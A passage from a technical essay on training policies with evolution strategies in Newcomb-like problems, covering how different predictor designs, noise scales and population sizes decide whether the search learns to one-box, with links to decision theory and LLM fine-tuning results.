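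A majority vote among three samples is less strict. It fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³, and the search climbs from any starting point above p = 0.09 but stops at p = 0.91. The return there is 10.2, slightly more than the policy would earn by always one-boxing. The policy can occasionally take the second box because the vote usually still fills the first. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about people: if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations of a participant, the participant may do best by choosing at random.

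### A predictor that reads the centre

An evolution strategy normally saves its centre θ and discards the candidates. A predictor connected to the latest saved policy therefore receives θ without the noise, so every candidate in the generation faces the same prediction and w = 0. In the notation V(π; π′) from the previous section, the search scores V(θ + σε; θ) when it should score V(θ + σε; θ + σε).

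Here is the earlier update by hand again, with the same four candidates but with a predictor that reads the centre, where p = 0.5:

| ε | p | Expected return | Return × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 6.77 | 4.06 |
| −0.6 | 0.354 | 8.23 | −4.94 |
| 1.3 | 0.786 | 6.07 | 7.89 |
| −1.3 | 0.214 | 8.93 | −11.61 |

The last column now adds up to −4.6 instead of 4.6, so θ moves to −0.57 instead of 0.57. The centre then takes one box 36% of the time, and its expected return in the next generation falls from 7.5 to 6.8. The search amounts to repeated retraining in small steps, and it too ends up taking both boxes.

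The predictor's record gives no warning of this. Suppose the centre one-boxes with probability 0.99 and the noise is small, so that all the candidates behave almost identically. A predictor that reads the centre then matches the agent's choice about 98% of the time, and so does one that reads the candidate. Their response weights are 0 and 1. (A predictor that has the centre together with the random seed for the noise can reconstruct the candidate, which brings w back to 1.)

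### A predictor that reads the population average

Suppose a car company tests N versions of its driving policy on the same roads in the same month. Other drivers can't tell the versions apart, so they respond to how cautious the cars are on average. The equivalent in Newcomb's problem is a predictor that fills every opaque box with probability p̄, the average p of the generation. Candidate i then has the expected return

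Fᵢ = Mp̄ + m(1 − pᵢ)

Each candidate contributes 1/N of the average, so its response weight is 1/N. The evolution-strategies estimator averages the products Fᵢεᵢ. If the noise vectors are independent, εᵢ is uncorrelated with every other candidate's p, and only the terms containing pᵢ remain:

E[Fᵢεᵢ] = (M/N − m) · E[pᵢεᵢ]

The last factor is positive because raising θ raises p. Raw returns with independent noise therefore favour one-boxing only if N is below M/m. With the dollar amounts, N can be as high as 999. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, M/m is 2 and the two terms cancel at N = 2, so N would have to be 1.

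Even where this effect exists, it is hard to use. Take the dollar amounts, 30 candidates, θ = 0 and σ = 1. The estimated slope averages about 6,700, but its standard deviation is about 91,000, because every return contains the same large term Mp̄ and the estimator multiplies it by random noise. The usual cure is to subtract the generation's mean return from each score, or to use mirrored noise, meaning the opposite pairs ε and −ε. Either one also removes the incentive to one-box:

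Fᵢ − F̄ = −m(pᵢ − p̄)

F(ε) − F(−ε) = −m(p₊ − p₋)

Here p₊ and p₋ are the one-boxing probabilities of the two candidates in a pair. M drops out of both formulas because all candidates in a generation face the same p̄.

Subtracting the mean return is less harmless here than subtracting a constant, because the mean depends on pᵢ through the average. Leaving candidate i's own return out of the mean doesn't help, because pᵢ still affects the other candidates' returns. Ranking the candidates, or keeping only the top fraction, also compares them within one generation and favours two-boxing for the same reason. The evolution strategy that Salimans and colleagues popularised can use both mirrored pairs and ranks, so with this predictor it would take both boxes at any population size.

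The solution is to let each candidate build its own reputation. The car company could test each version in a different town, where drivers would encounter only that version and have time to learn how it behaves.

### A predictor that learns from past behaviour

Suppose each candidate plays H rounds, and in every round the predictor responds to the policy that was playing L rounds earlier. For the first L rounds, the prediction depends on whatever played before the candidate, with one-boxing probability r. After that, it depends on the candidate. The total expected return is

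J = L[Mr + m(1 − p)] + (H − L)[Mp + m(1 − p)]

and its slope in p is (H − L)M − Hm. The search favours one-boxing when

H > LM/(M − m)

This is the same threshold as before, with a response weight that averages 1 − L/H over an evaluation of H rounds, where L is the lag. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, the evaluation must last more than twice as long as the lag. If the lag is 10 rounds, the slope is −25 for an evaluation of 15 rounds and +50 for one of 30. With the dollar amounts, H only has to exceed 1.001 times L.

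Many predictors would fill the box according to how often the agent one-boxed in its last K rounds, rather than what it did in a single past round. If the evaluation lasts at least K rounds, such a predictor acts on average like one with a lag of (K + 1)/2, so a 19-round memory is equivalent to a lag of 10.

Mirrored noise also causes a problem here if the two members of a pair play one after the other. The second member starts with the reputation of its opposite, which favors the candidate that one-boxes less. This subtracts LM/2 from the slope and, with the payoffs of 10 and 5, raises the requirement from H > 2L to H > 3L. At L = 10 and H = 25, the correct slope is +25, but the mirrored estimate averages −25. Alternating which member goes first makes no difference. A better remedy is to let each candidate play L unscored rounds before the evaluation starts. The predictor then responds to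 the candidate itself in every scored round, so w is 1, but each candidate needs L extra rounds.

A lagging predictor changes the problem, because one-boxing in one round causes predictions of one-boxing in later rounds. Neal's conditions exclude this by letting each participant play only once. A learner that values single actions could also learn to one-box here, if it keeps track of its past choices and gives them credit for later rewards. If the policy can see the round number, both kinds of learner would learn to take both boxes in the last L rounds, since no scored prediction responds to those choices.

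Chen and Huang mention earlier work on environments that adjust gradually to the deployed policy. The methods in that work are designed to find performatively stable policies, so in Newcomb's problem they would settle on two-boxing no matter how long each policy stayed in place.

### Correlation without response

A policy can be correlated with good outcomes even if changing the policy would not improve them. The standard example is the smoking lesion, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, but smoking is harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls such cases medical Newcomb problems. Because smoking is evidence of cancer, someone who computes expected utilities from the correlation would decide against smoking, while someone who reasons causally would smoke if they enjoyed it.

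Suppose good health is worth 10 and smoking is worth 5. Half of all agents have the lesion, which deprives them of good health. Agents with the lesion abstain from smoking 20% of the time, and the others abstain 80% of the time. Abstainers then average 8 and smokers average 7, so abstaining looks better in a record of past cases, even though any given agent would gain 5 by smoking.

An evolution strategy ignores this correlation. It draws the noise ε at random, so ε can't be correlated with the lesion, and the lesion's effect on returns averages out of the estimate. What remains is the 5 from smoking. The response weight is zero however closely smoking and cancer go together, and the search learns to smoke. (A search that keeps its winners, along with whatever else they inherited, can be fooled for longer.)

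A predictor that reads the centre has the same structure as the lesion. The centre is a common cause of the prediction and of how the candidates behave, and a training log will show the two moving together. Take 100 rounds from a generation whose centre one-boxes 90% of the time and 100 from a generation where it one-boxes 10% of the time, with little noise in either:

| | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing |
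|---|---|---|
| Centre at p = 0.9 | 9 | 14 |
| Centre at p = 0.1 | 1 | 6 |
| Both generations pooled | 8.2 | 6.8 |

One-boxing appears better in the pooled log, although two-boxing was better by 5 in each generation. Such a log does not show that the predictor responds to the candidates.

Philosophers have a related argument called the *tickle defence*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ellery Eells argued that an agent's beliefs and desires are the common cause of its choice and of the prediction. An agent that knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, so it would take both boxes even if it followed evidential decision theory. Critics reply that real agents may not know themselves that well. An evolution strategy doesn't need this self-knowledge, because all the candidates it compares in a generation share the same centre.

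### Is the search causal or evidential?

When w = 1, the search selects the action that evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld's result that repeating what has worked leads to evidential decision theory does not explain this, because it concerns learning from a record of choices and rewards. In the lesion case, such a record favours abstaining, whereas an evolution strategy selects smoking.

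*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) is a better match. It describes the data an agent would need to apply each theory. For evidential decision theory, it is enough to observe what similar agents do and what they get. Causal decision theory requires an experiment that randomly assigns actions to agents in a way the predictor can't foresee. If the experiment randomly assigns whole decision rules instead, it produces a model for what the paper calls *updateless* causal decision theory. This theory chooses the rule that would cause the best results, without first taking into account what the agent observes in the particular case.

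Adding random noise to a policy's parameters is an experiment of this last kind. The theory also gives the same answer as the search in Newcomb's problem, which is to take one box. The answers still match when both boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the million. Ordinary causal and evidential theories both recommend taking two boxes there, because the agent can see that the money is in place. Let p be the policy's probability of one-boxing when the box is full, and suppose it takes both boxes when the box is empty. The expected return is then 10p + 5(1 − p²), which increases throughout, from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, so the search finds a policy that one-boxes.

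This supports the causal decision theorist's reply. The search fixes the parameters before the predictor looks at them, so the parameters cause the prediction, and choosing the ones that fill the box is not puzzling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal decision theorists can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the problem arises and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, found the same pattern in a model of evolution where predictors observe each individual's type. Evolution favours the type that takes its own predictability into account and one-boxes. Their explicit causal analysis showed that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, but it does need predictors that can observe the individual. If the predictors knew only the mix of types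 in the population, two-boxers would presumably win.

The causal reading also explains the failure with a predictor that reads the centre. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that causal decision theorists who can bind themselves to a future choice benefit from doing so before the prediction. But if the prediction was made before they were born, they can't influence it, so they take both boxes and leave with $1,000. A comment on the essay *can you control the past* makes the same point about agents that start with causal decision theory and then adopt a better one. They would one-box only if the prediction depended on them as they were after the change. A candidate facing a predictor that reads the centre is like Meacham's agents born after the prediction, because the prediction doesn't depend on the noise that distinguishes it from other candidates.

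The payoff table from Bell and colleagues is also a prisoner's dilemma, with one-boxing as cooperation and the predictor's forecast as the other player's move. If the other player is a twin with the same source code, MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless causal decision theory defects, because a physical change to one player's policy leaves the twin's unchanged. Functional decision theory cooperates. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) explains that the choice is based on what would follow if the agent's decision function gave a different output, and the twin computes that function too. An evolution strategy cooperates if the program loads the noisy candidate into both players and defects if the twin runs the centre. The result depends on where the noise physically goes, so this is causal reasoning applied to parameters. The strategy couldn't match functional decision theory when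 the noise doesn't reach the twin, because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, nobody can yet say how to measure the effects of a purely logical change by experiment.

Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that causal decision theory supports one-boxing once the agent's model includes how its own beliefs, desires and intentions cause its action. Neal objects that Spohn treats the decision as made before the prediction, whereas people can reconsider and change their minds afterwards. This objection is reasonable for people but weaker for a trained network, because a candidate's parameters stay fixed throughout the episode, so any reconsidering it does is part of the policy that the predictor examined.

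All of this assumes that the return is the payoff the agent received. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studied agents that an overseer rewards according to its own estimate of how well things went. The agent's decision theory determines the behaviour if the overseer sees the payoff, but the overseer's theory determines it if the overseer sees only the action. With the original dollar amounts and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an overseer that sees only the action and uses ordinary conditional expectations scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. An overseer that sees only the action and reasons causally always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. A whole-policy search trained on the causal overseer's scores would select a policy that takes both boxes, even with a predictor that predicts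 every candidate perfectly, because the contents of the box never affect the difference between the scores.

### A test with two copies of the policy

A direct way to check an environment is to separate the policy that acts from the policy that the predictor examines. Write V(a; b) for the expected return when a copy with parameters a acts and the predictor examines a copy with parameters b. The test uses three central differences around the current θ:

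Acting slope: A = [V(θ + δ; θ) − V(θ − δ; θ)] / 2δ

Shown slope: B = [V(θ; θ + δ) − V(θ; θ − δ)] / 2δ

Total slope: T = [F(θ + δ) − F(θ − δ)] / 2δ

F is the return that the real search records for a candidate, using whatever connection to the predictor it normally uses. A and B require overriding that connection, but T must leave it alone. If the predictor responds fully to the candidate, T equals A + B, at least for small steps. If it doesn't respond at all, T equals A. In general, an estimate of the response weight is

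w = (T − A)/B

In Newcomb's problem with θ = 0 and δ = 1, the acting slope is −1.16 and the shown slope is 2.31. These are the direct part and the predictor's part of the gradient, measured separately. The total depends on the connection:

| What the predictor responds to | T | Estimated w |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 1.16 | 1 |
| The centre | −1.16 | 0 |
| The generation's average, with mirrored noise | −1.16 | 0 |
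| Behaviour 10 rounds earlier, 15-round evaluation (per round) | −0.39 | 0.33 |
| Behaviour 10 rounds earlier, 30-round evaluation (per round) | 0.39 | 0.67 |

T alone shows which way the search will go, and A and B help explain why. If T is negative but A + B is positive, one-boxing would score higher than two-boxing with a full response, but the prediction isn't following the candidate closely enough. If A + B is also negative, one-boxing would score lower at this θ even with a full response, so making the prediction follow the candidate more closely won't change the direction of the search.

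Running about 500 single-round episodes at each of the six settings in the formulas brings the standard error of w down to roughly 0.1. That is enough to distinguish a predictor that responds to the candidate from one that responds to the centre, but not to check a threshold of 0.001. For a network with many parameters, θ ± δ becomes θ ± δu, where u is a direction in parameter space along which p changes noticeably. If p barely changes along u, all three slopes are close to zero and their ratio is meaningless.

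The test should change p in steps about as large as those the search itself makes. Testing only two extreme policies, one that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes, can miss a problem. A predictor that forecasts whichever action is more likely would tell the extremes apart perfectly, but its forecast wouldn't change if p rose from 0.2 to 0.3. Repeating the test at several values of p is also worthwhile, because a rule such as p⁴ responds strongly near p = 1 and hardly at all near p = 0.

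When the predictor is a population of people, an experimenter can't give it a second copy of the policy but can still run part of the test. In Bell and colleagues' driving example, secretly switching styles from day to day measures the acting slope, A. Deploying each style openly and waiting for drivers to adjust measures the total slope, T. The difference, T − A, is how much the drivers' response adds to or subtracts from the return.

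## Setting the noise scale

The noise scale σ affects which policy an evolution strategy ends up with. The search raises the average return of a Gaussian cloud of candidates, and the best center for the cloud can depend on its width. We assume from here on that the predictor reads each candidate's own p, so the response weight is 1.

With the return J(p) = 5 + 5p, the search ends up one-boxing at any σ, though a larger σ slows the climb. Noise flattens the slope at θ = 0 from 1.25 to 1.03 with σ = 1, as before, and to 0.76 with σ = 2. The noise scale matters much more when the predictor's response jumps as p changes.

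### A predictor with a threshold

Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if p is at least 0.9 and otherwise leaves it empty. (A regulator that licenses a self-driving car only if it yields at least 90% of the time would have the same effect.) The return is then

J(p) = 5(1 − p) for p below 0.9

J(p) = 10 + 5(1 − p) for p of 0.9 or more

The best policy has p = 0.9 exactly and earns 10.5. Always one-boxing earns 10, always two-boxing earns 5, and a policy just short of the threshold earns only about 0.5. Except at the jump at p = 0.9, the slope in p is −5, which favours two-boxing. At θ = 0 with δ = 1, the two-copy test misses the jump because neither copy shown to the predictor reaches 0.9.

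The jump lies at θ = ln 9, or about 2.20. Averaging over the cloud turns it into a smooth rise:

J_σ(θ) = 5 − 5 · E[p(θ + σε)] + 10 · Φ((θ − 2.20)/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so the last term is 10 times the share of candidates that reach the threshold. The slope is

dJ_σ/dθ = −5 · E[p(1 − p)] + (10/σ) · φ((2.20 − θ)/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and the average runs over the candidates. The first term is the cost of taking the second box less often, and the second comes from winning the prize more often. As *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) points out, a slope of this kind exists even when the candidates' own returns are discontinuous. At θ = 0 it works out as follows:

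| σ | Candidates reaching the threshold | Second-box term | Prize term | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | practically none | −1.247 | 0 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 1.4% | −1.033 | 0.357 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 14% | −0.757 | 1.091 | +0.33 |

The search finds the prize only with the widest noise. The slope changes sign at a σ just under 1.5. With σ = 2, a learning rate of 0.5 and exact average returns, the centre passes the threshold within seven updates.

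With a central difference, both candidates here miss the threshold for any δ below 2.20, and the estimated slope is negative. At δ = 2.5 one of them reaches it, and the estimate jumps to +1.15.

In theory, a larger prize lowers the σ required. With the original $1,000,000 and $1,000, the slope at θ = 0 is already positive at σ = 0.55. But at that σ only about one candidate in 31,000 reaches the threshold, and the whole prize term comes from those candidates. A search with 30 candidates per generation would almost never sample one, so the second-box term would push it to two-boxing. The share of candidates that reach the prize is therefore a better guide for choosing σ than the sign of the theoretical slope.

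### The safety margin

Once past the threshold, the search doesn't stop at p = 0.9. A centre at exactly 0.9 earns 10.5 itself, but half of its candidates fall short and lose the 10, so with narrow noise the cloud averages only 5.5. The search moves up until the few candidates still falling short cost as much as the second box is worth. Solving for zero slope gives these values:

| σ | p needed at the start | p where the search settles | Return of the centre |
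|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 10.38 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.995 | 10.03 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.9999 | 10.00 |

A search that starts below the value in the second column ends up two-boxing. In all three cases the centre settles between three and four noise scales above the threshold (measured in θ), where fewer than two candidates in 1,000 fall below it.

This margin lowers the return by up to half a point, but it lets the trained policy tolerate small changes. If the predictor's threshold later rose from 0.9 to 0.93, the return of the policy trained with σ = 0.1 would drop from 10.38 to 0.38, while the other two policies would lose nothing. A genetic algorithm that preserves its best individual has no such margin. With exact returns, it would favour an individual just above 0.9, because it scores each individual without averaging over its neighbours.

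### Robustness in a walking robot

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to this property soon after Salimans and colleagues popularised evolution strategies. Lehman and colleagues argued that the method maximises the average reward over a fixed-width cloud of policies, though many readers had taken it for a noisy way of computing an ordinary gradient. Because the method can't narrow the cloud around a delicate solution, it moves towards solutions that tolerate perturbation.

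They first showed this on two-dimensional landscapes. One had a zero-reward gap with higher ground beyond it, which is close to the threshold problem. An evolution strategy with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap, and finite differences did not. Adding momentum, which keeps a search moving in its recent direction, got finite differences across too. But on a control landscape with nothing beyond the edge, momentum carried the finite-difference search over it, while the evolution strategy stayed on the high ground. Its outermost candidates had already sampled what lay beyond. (Crossing a valley in this way can also take a search to a costly commitment.)

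The larger experiment used a simulated humanoid robot controlled by a network of about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks with each of three methods: an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02, a genetic algorithm with σ = 0.00224, and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. All the networks walked about equally well, with scores near 6,000. They then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each network, ran every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their performance than networks trained with either of the other methods (p < 0.01). The genetic algorithm's networks did worse even when the perturbations were as small as those used in their training.

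This is good evidence that the averaging produces the robustness, and that random mutation alone does not. TRPO never perturbs parameters at random, yet its networks were more robust than the genetic algorithm's. The value σ = 0.02 came from the settings Salimans and colleagues used for performance, and was not chosen to make the networks robust. Lehman and colleagues left open whether a policy that tolerates changes to its parameters also tolerates other disturbances. In the threshold problem it does, because a stricter predictor and a lower θ can make the policy fail in the same way.

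### Wide noise in language models

Noise that looks too wide also worked better in recent experiments with language models. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles with 30 candidates per generation. With σ = 0.001, partway through training every candidate scored worse than the centre, yet the centre kept improving. With σ = 0.0001 or 0.00025, some candidates beat the centre, but training made much less progress. Apparently it is enough for some candidates to be less bad than others, although Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that perturbations occasionally produce a candidate better than the centre.

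The explanation is that random perturbations of billions of parameters all have nearly the same length, so a downward-curving reward landscape lowers every candidate's score by a similar amount. The remaining differences in score reflect how good each direction is. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tried the same 300 directions at several noise scales and found that scores at large scales mostly correlated with scores at small ones. Averaging also helped, since following only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the size of a normal update, improved the model less than the usual weighted sum did.

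Their model of the trade-off gives a best noise scale:

σ* = (2s² / tr[Q²])^(1/4)

Here s is the standard deviation of the error in a candidate's measured return, and tr[Q²] is the sum of the squared curvatures of the return over all directions. Measurement error hides the differences between candidates when the noise is too narrow, and curvature hides them when it is too wide. The fourth root makes σ* change slowly, so quadrupling s only doubles σ*.

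In Newcomb's problem with the threshold predictor and one episode per candidate, the standard deviation of a single candidate's slope estimate at θ = 0 falls from about 35 at σ = 0.1 to 3.6 at σ = 2.

However, the formula is unreliable for finding a threshold, because it uses only the curvature near the centre, and local measurements can't show how far away a jump is. For example, when θ = −1 and each candidate's return is an average over 100 episodes, the error s is 0.22, the curvature is 0.45, and σ* is 0.83. At that scale practically no candidate reaches p = 0.9, and the search goes to two-boxing. With σ = 3 it would have found the prize.

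### What wide noise misses

Wide noise can also lose a good policy that narrow noise would keep. Suppose the predictor fills the box only when p is between 0.85 and 0.95, perhaps because it distrusts policies that one-box almost without exception. This band is 1.21 wide in θ. With σ = 2, at most 24% of candidates land in the band and the smoothed slope is negative everywhere, so the search ends at a two-boxing policy even if it starts in the middle of the band. With σ = 0.3, a search that starts in the band stays there, at p of about 0.91. Lehman and colleagues similarly found that, on a landscape with a path that narrowed as it rose, a strategy with σ = 0.12 stopped partway, while strategies with narrower noise got further.

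They also built a ring-shaped landscape in which the reward is high around a hole and zero inside it. With σ = 0.16, the cloud settled with its centre in the hole. Its candidates scored well on average, but the centre, which is the policy one would normally save, scored zero. In Dailey and colleagues' runs, the centre scored higher than all of its candidates. The candidates' average return is therefore a poor guide to the centre's return, which can be higher or lower.

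### Damage to unrelated skills

A large network that learns to one-box should keep its other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used an evolution strategy to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown puzzle and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Countdown accuracy had nearly peaked after about 200 iterations, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that computes gradients by backpropagation. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had.

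Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found milder damage in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on four tasks in turn. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy but rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The model clearly lost earlier skills when the evolution strategy ran for 300 iterations per task, but remained comparatively stable with 100.

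Hoy and colleagues explain the movement as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have no effect on the task, and in those directions each update adds only noise. After T updates of a network with d parameters, using N candidates per generation and learning rate α, the expected squared distance from the start is

α²Td/N

For their run, with α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task, and they measured 87.28. After all four tasks it gives 173, and they measured 173.00.

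σ does not appear in this formula. The updates in these experiments use *z-scores*, which means subtracting the generation's mean return from each candidate's return and dividing by the standard deviation. As Dailey and colleagues show, this makes the length of a step almost independent of σ. The noise scale affects only how much of the step points in a useful direction, and that is very little. In their 7-billion-parameter model, each unit of useful movement came with about 15,000 units of irrelevant movement.

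Wide noise does more damage in practice mainly because, by convention, α scales with σ. Hoy and colleagues set α = σ/2, following Qiu and colleagues, so doubling σ also doubles the distance the parameters drift. Dailey and colleagues instead held α fixed while varying σ. Someone who needs wide noise to reach a threshold should also hold α fixed, which avoids most of the extra drift.

### Choosing and shrinking σ

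Salimans and colleagues saw no benefit from adapting σ during training, so they kept it fixed. A fixed σ is reasonable when the return changes smoothly with p. If the return jumps at a threshold, the search may need a large σ to find the prize and a smaller one to gain the last half point, so σ should decrease on a schedule. The procedure below combines the calculations above with settings from published experiments.

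1. **Measure the spread in behaviour.** In the one-parameter policy, θ is the log-odds of one-boxing, ln(p/(1 − p)). In a network, perturb the parameters about 100 times, compute the log-odds for each copy, and take the standard deviation. The values of σ in the tables above correspond to this spread. For small noise it is proportional to the network's σ, so if σ = 0.001 gives a spread of 0.4, a spread of 2 needs a σ of roughly 0.005. Repeat the measurement during training, because the same σ has less effect as the weights grow. Salimans and colleagues used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights slightly, to prevent them from outgrowing the noise.

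2. **Scan outwards.** Start with a small σ, double it several times, and score a batch of candidates at each value. If a group of much higher returns appears at some width, there is probably a jump within reach. Choose a σ at which about one candidate in ten gets the higher return. If candidates stop functioning at the rest of the task before any such group appears, noise alone won't find the prize, and the search needs a starting policy that already one-boxes more often.

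3. **Keep the learning rate separate.** Hold α fixed while comparing noise scales. Score the unperturbed centre once per generation as well, which costs one extra evaluation and catches the case where the cloud does well and its centre does not.

4. **Start shrinking when the centre passes the threshold.** Waiting until the search has settled is a mistake. At σ = 2 the centre eventually settles at θ = 9.45, where the sigmoid is so flat that returning to p = 0.92 with σ = 0.1 would take about 5,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.5. From θ = 5 it would take fewer than 60. In a pricing task, Chayti and colleagues multiplied the size of their perturbations by 0.96 after every update. At that rate σ falls from 2 to 0.1 in about 73 updates.

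5. **Reduce the learning rate along with σ.** This applies to updates that use raw returns. A narrow cloud makes the threshold steep again. At σ = 0.1 a centre exactly on the threshold has a slope of 39, so a learning rate of 0.5 would throw θ from 2.2 to about 22. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a worst-case bound of 2/σ² on how quickly the smoothed slope can change, even for a discontinuous reward such as right-or-wrong scoring. A cautious rule is therefore to cut the learning rate to a quarter whenever σ halves. Language models tolerate much higher rates than the bound allows, probably because their average curvature is far below the worst case.

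6. **Set a floor.** The error in a slope estimate grows as σ shrinks, as in Chen and Huang's error bound, so σ should not go to zero. On a gridworld that responds to the policy, Chayti and colleagues tuned a standard two-point search and let the perturbation length fall only from 4.0 to 3.0, reaching the floor after about 156,000 episodes. The starting length of 4.0 was the largest they tried, so an even larger one might have done better. The wanted safety margin sets another floor. Because the search settles about three noise scales above the threshold, a final σ of 0.43 gives a p of about 0.97 when the threshold is 0.9.

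7. **Stop when the return levels off.** Test a few unrelated skills at regular intervals and keep the earlier checkpoints. In Abdi and colleagues' experiment, the iterations after the first 200 added almost nothing on the new task and continued to erode the old skill.

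## Choosing the population size

The population size N is the number of candidates that the search scores in each generation. A larger population gives a more reliable direction but costs more episodes. We still assume that the predictor reads every candidate correctly, so one-boxing can look worse than two-boxing only through bad luck in the episodes. (With a predictor that reads the population average, a larger population does harm, because each candidate then has less influence on the prediction.)

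### How many episodes show that one-boxing pays

The return of a single episode varies for two reasons. The opaque box adds 10 with probability p, and the second box adds 5 with probability 1 − p. The two draws are independent, so their variances add up:

Var = 100p(1 − p) + 25p(1 − p) = 125p(1 − p)

A central difference at θ = 0 with δ = 1 compares two candidates, one with p = 0.731 and the other with p = 0.269. Each return has a variance of 24.6, so the difference between them has a variance of 49.2, or a standard deviation of 7.0, while its expected value is only 2.31. Averaging n pairs of episodes reduces the standard error to 7.0/√n. With about 37 pairs, the expected difference is twice the standard error, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 2% of the time. With δ = 0.1, the expected difference shrinks to 0.25 and the standard deviation is 7.9, so the same confidence takes about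 4,000 pairs.

For general prizes, with p₊ and p₋ as the one-boxing probabilities of the two candidates, the number of pairs is

n = 4(M² + m²)[p₊(1 − p₊) + p₋(1 − p₋)] / [(M − m)(p₊ − p₋)]²

With prizes of 10 and 5 it depends heavily on where the search starts:

| Starting policy | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 50% (θ = 0) | 4,000 | 37 | 7 |
| p = 5% (θ = −3) | 22,000 | 240 | 59 |
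| p = 0.7% (θ = −5) | 150,000 | 1,700 | 430 |

When a policy almost always takes both boxes, its perturbed copies do too, so the search has little to compare. The prizes matter less. With the original dollar amounts, every entry is about a fifth as large, because the second box then holds too little to add noticeable noise or cost. But if the second box held 9 instead of 5, the entries would be 36 times as large.

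When the predictor is a program, the two candidates in a pair can use the same random numbers, as described earlier. At θ = 0, this reduces the 4,000 pairs to about 380 and the 37 pairs to about 23.

### More candidates, or more episodes for each

Suppose an evolution strategy scores mirrored pairs at θ = 0 with σ = 1 and runs K episodes per candidate. Its slope estimate varies because the noise vectors are random and because the episodes are. Working out both parts for a single pair gives a variance of about

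1.6 + 9.0/K

around a true slope of 1.03. Extra episodes reduce only the second part, while extra pairs reduce both. With 80 episodes to spend, 40 pairs with one episode per candidate give a standard error of 0.51, and 4 pairs with ten episodes per candidate give 0.79. If trying a new candidate costs nothing extra, one episode each is always the best use of a fixed number of episodes.

In a predictor environment, each new candidate often requires extra time before scoring. A lagging predictor may need ten unscored rounds before it responds to the candidate, or a simulator may take as long to analyze a policy as ten episodes take to play. If this extra time is as long as c episodes for each candidate, the best number of scored episodes per candidate is √(9.0c/1.6), or about 2.4√c. For c = 10, that is roughly 8. The search then needs about 370 rounds, including the unscored ones, to estimate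 a slope that is twice its standard error, compared with about 870 if it scores each candidate only once.

A search doesn't need that much certainty in every generation, because its updates add up. A single pair with δ = 1 and one episode per candidate favours one-boxing 56% of the time, favours two-boxing 28% of the time, and ties the rest of the time. The risk is moving the centre too far on such weak evidence. With one pair per update and a learning rate of 0.5, a typical random step is three times as long as the expected useful step. A few unlucky steps could carry θ to −5, where, according to the table, finding the way back takes about 45 times as much sampling as it did at the start.

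Small populations need small learning rates. With updates that use z-scores, the useful movement after T generations is proportional to αT, and the squared random drift is α²Td/N, as in the formula from Hoy and colleagues. Doubling the population size N and the learning rate α while halving T leaves both unchanged and uses the same number of evaluations. So as long as the steps are short, a large population mostly saves time, because its candidates can run in parallel.

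### What changes with many parameters

In a network with d parameters, almost all of the estimated gradient is error. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) show in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that with N mirrored pairs, the expected squared error is exactly (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient when the return is locally linear and measured without noise. For 7 billion parameters and 30 directions, the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient, which agrees with the ratio of irrelevant to useful movement that Dailey and colleagues reported.

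This sounds hopeless, but most of the error can be harmless. Suppose that p depends on the parameters only through their component along one direction u:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−u·θ))

If u has length 1, the Gaussian noise along it is a standard normal variable, as in the one-parameter policy. The estimate along u therefore has the same mean and variance as before, and about 40 single-episode pairs are enough to detect the advantage of one-boxing, however many parameters the network has. The centre also moves randomly in all the other directions, but the return doesn't depend on them. If the return depends on k directions instead of one, the formula applies with k in place of d.

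Salimans and colleagues made the same point with a regression that predicts y from features x. Feeding the model two copies of x doubles the number of parameters without making the problem harder. They concluded that how hard the search is depends on the problem's intrinsic dimension, not on the size of the network.

In real networks, unlike this ideal case, the other directions usually affect something, if only unrelated skills, and long random steps along them lower the return through curvature. Dailey and colleagues find that an update achieves its full improvement once its noise is short enough to avoid lowering the return this way, even if the noise is still far longer than the useful part.

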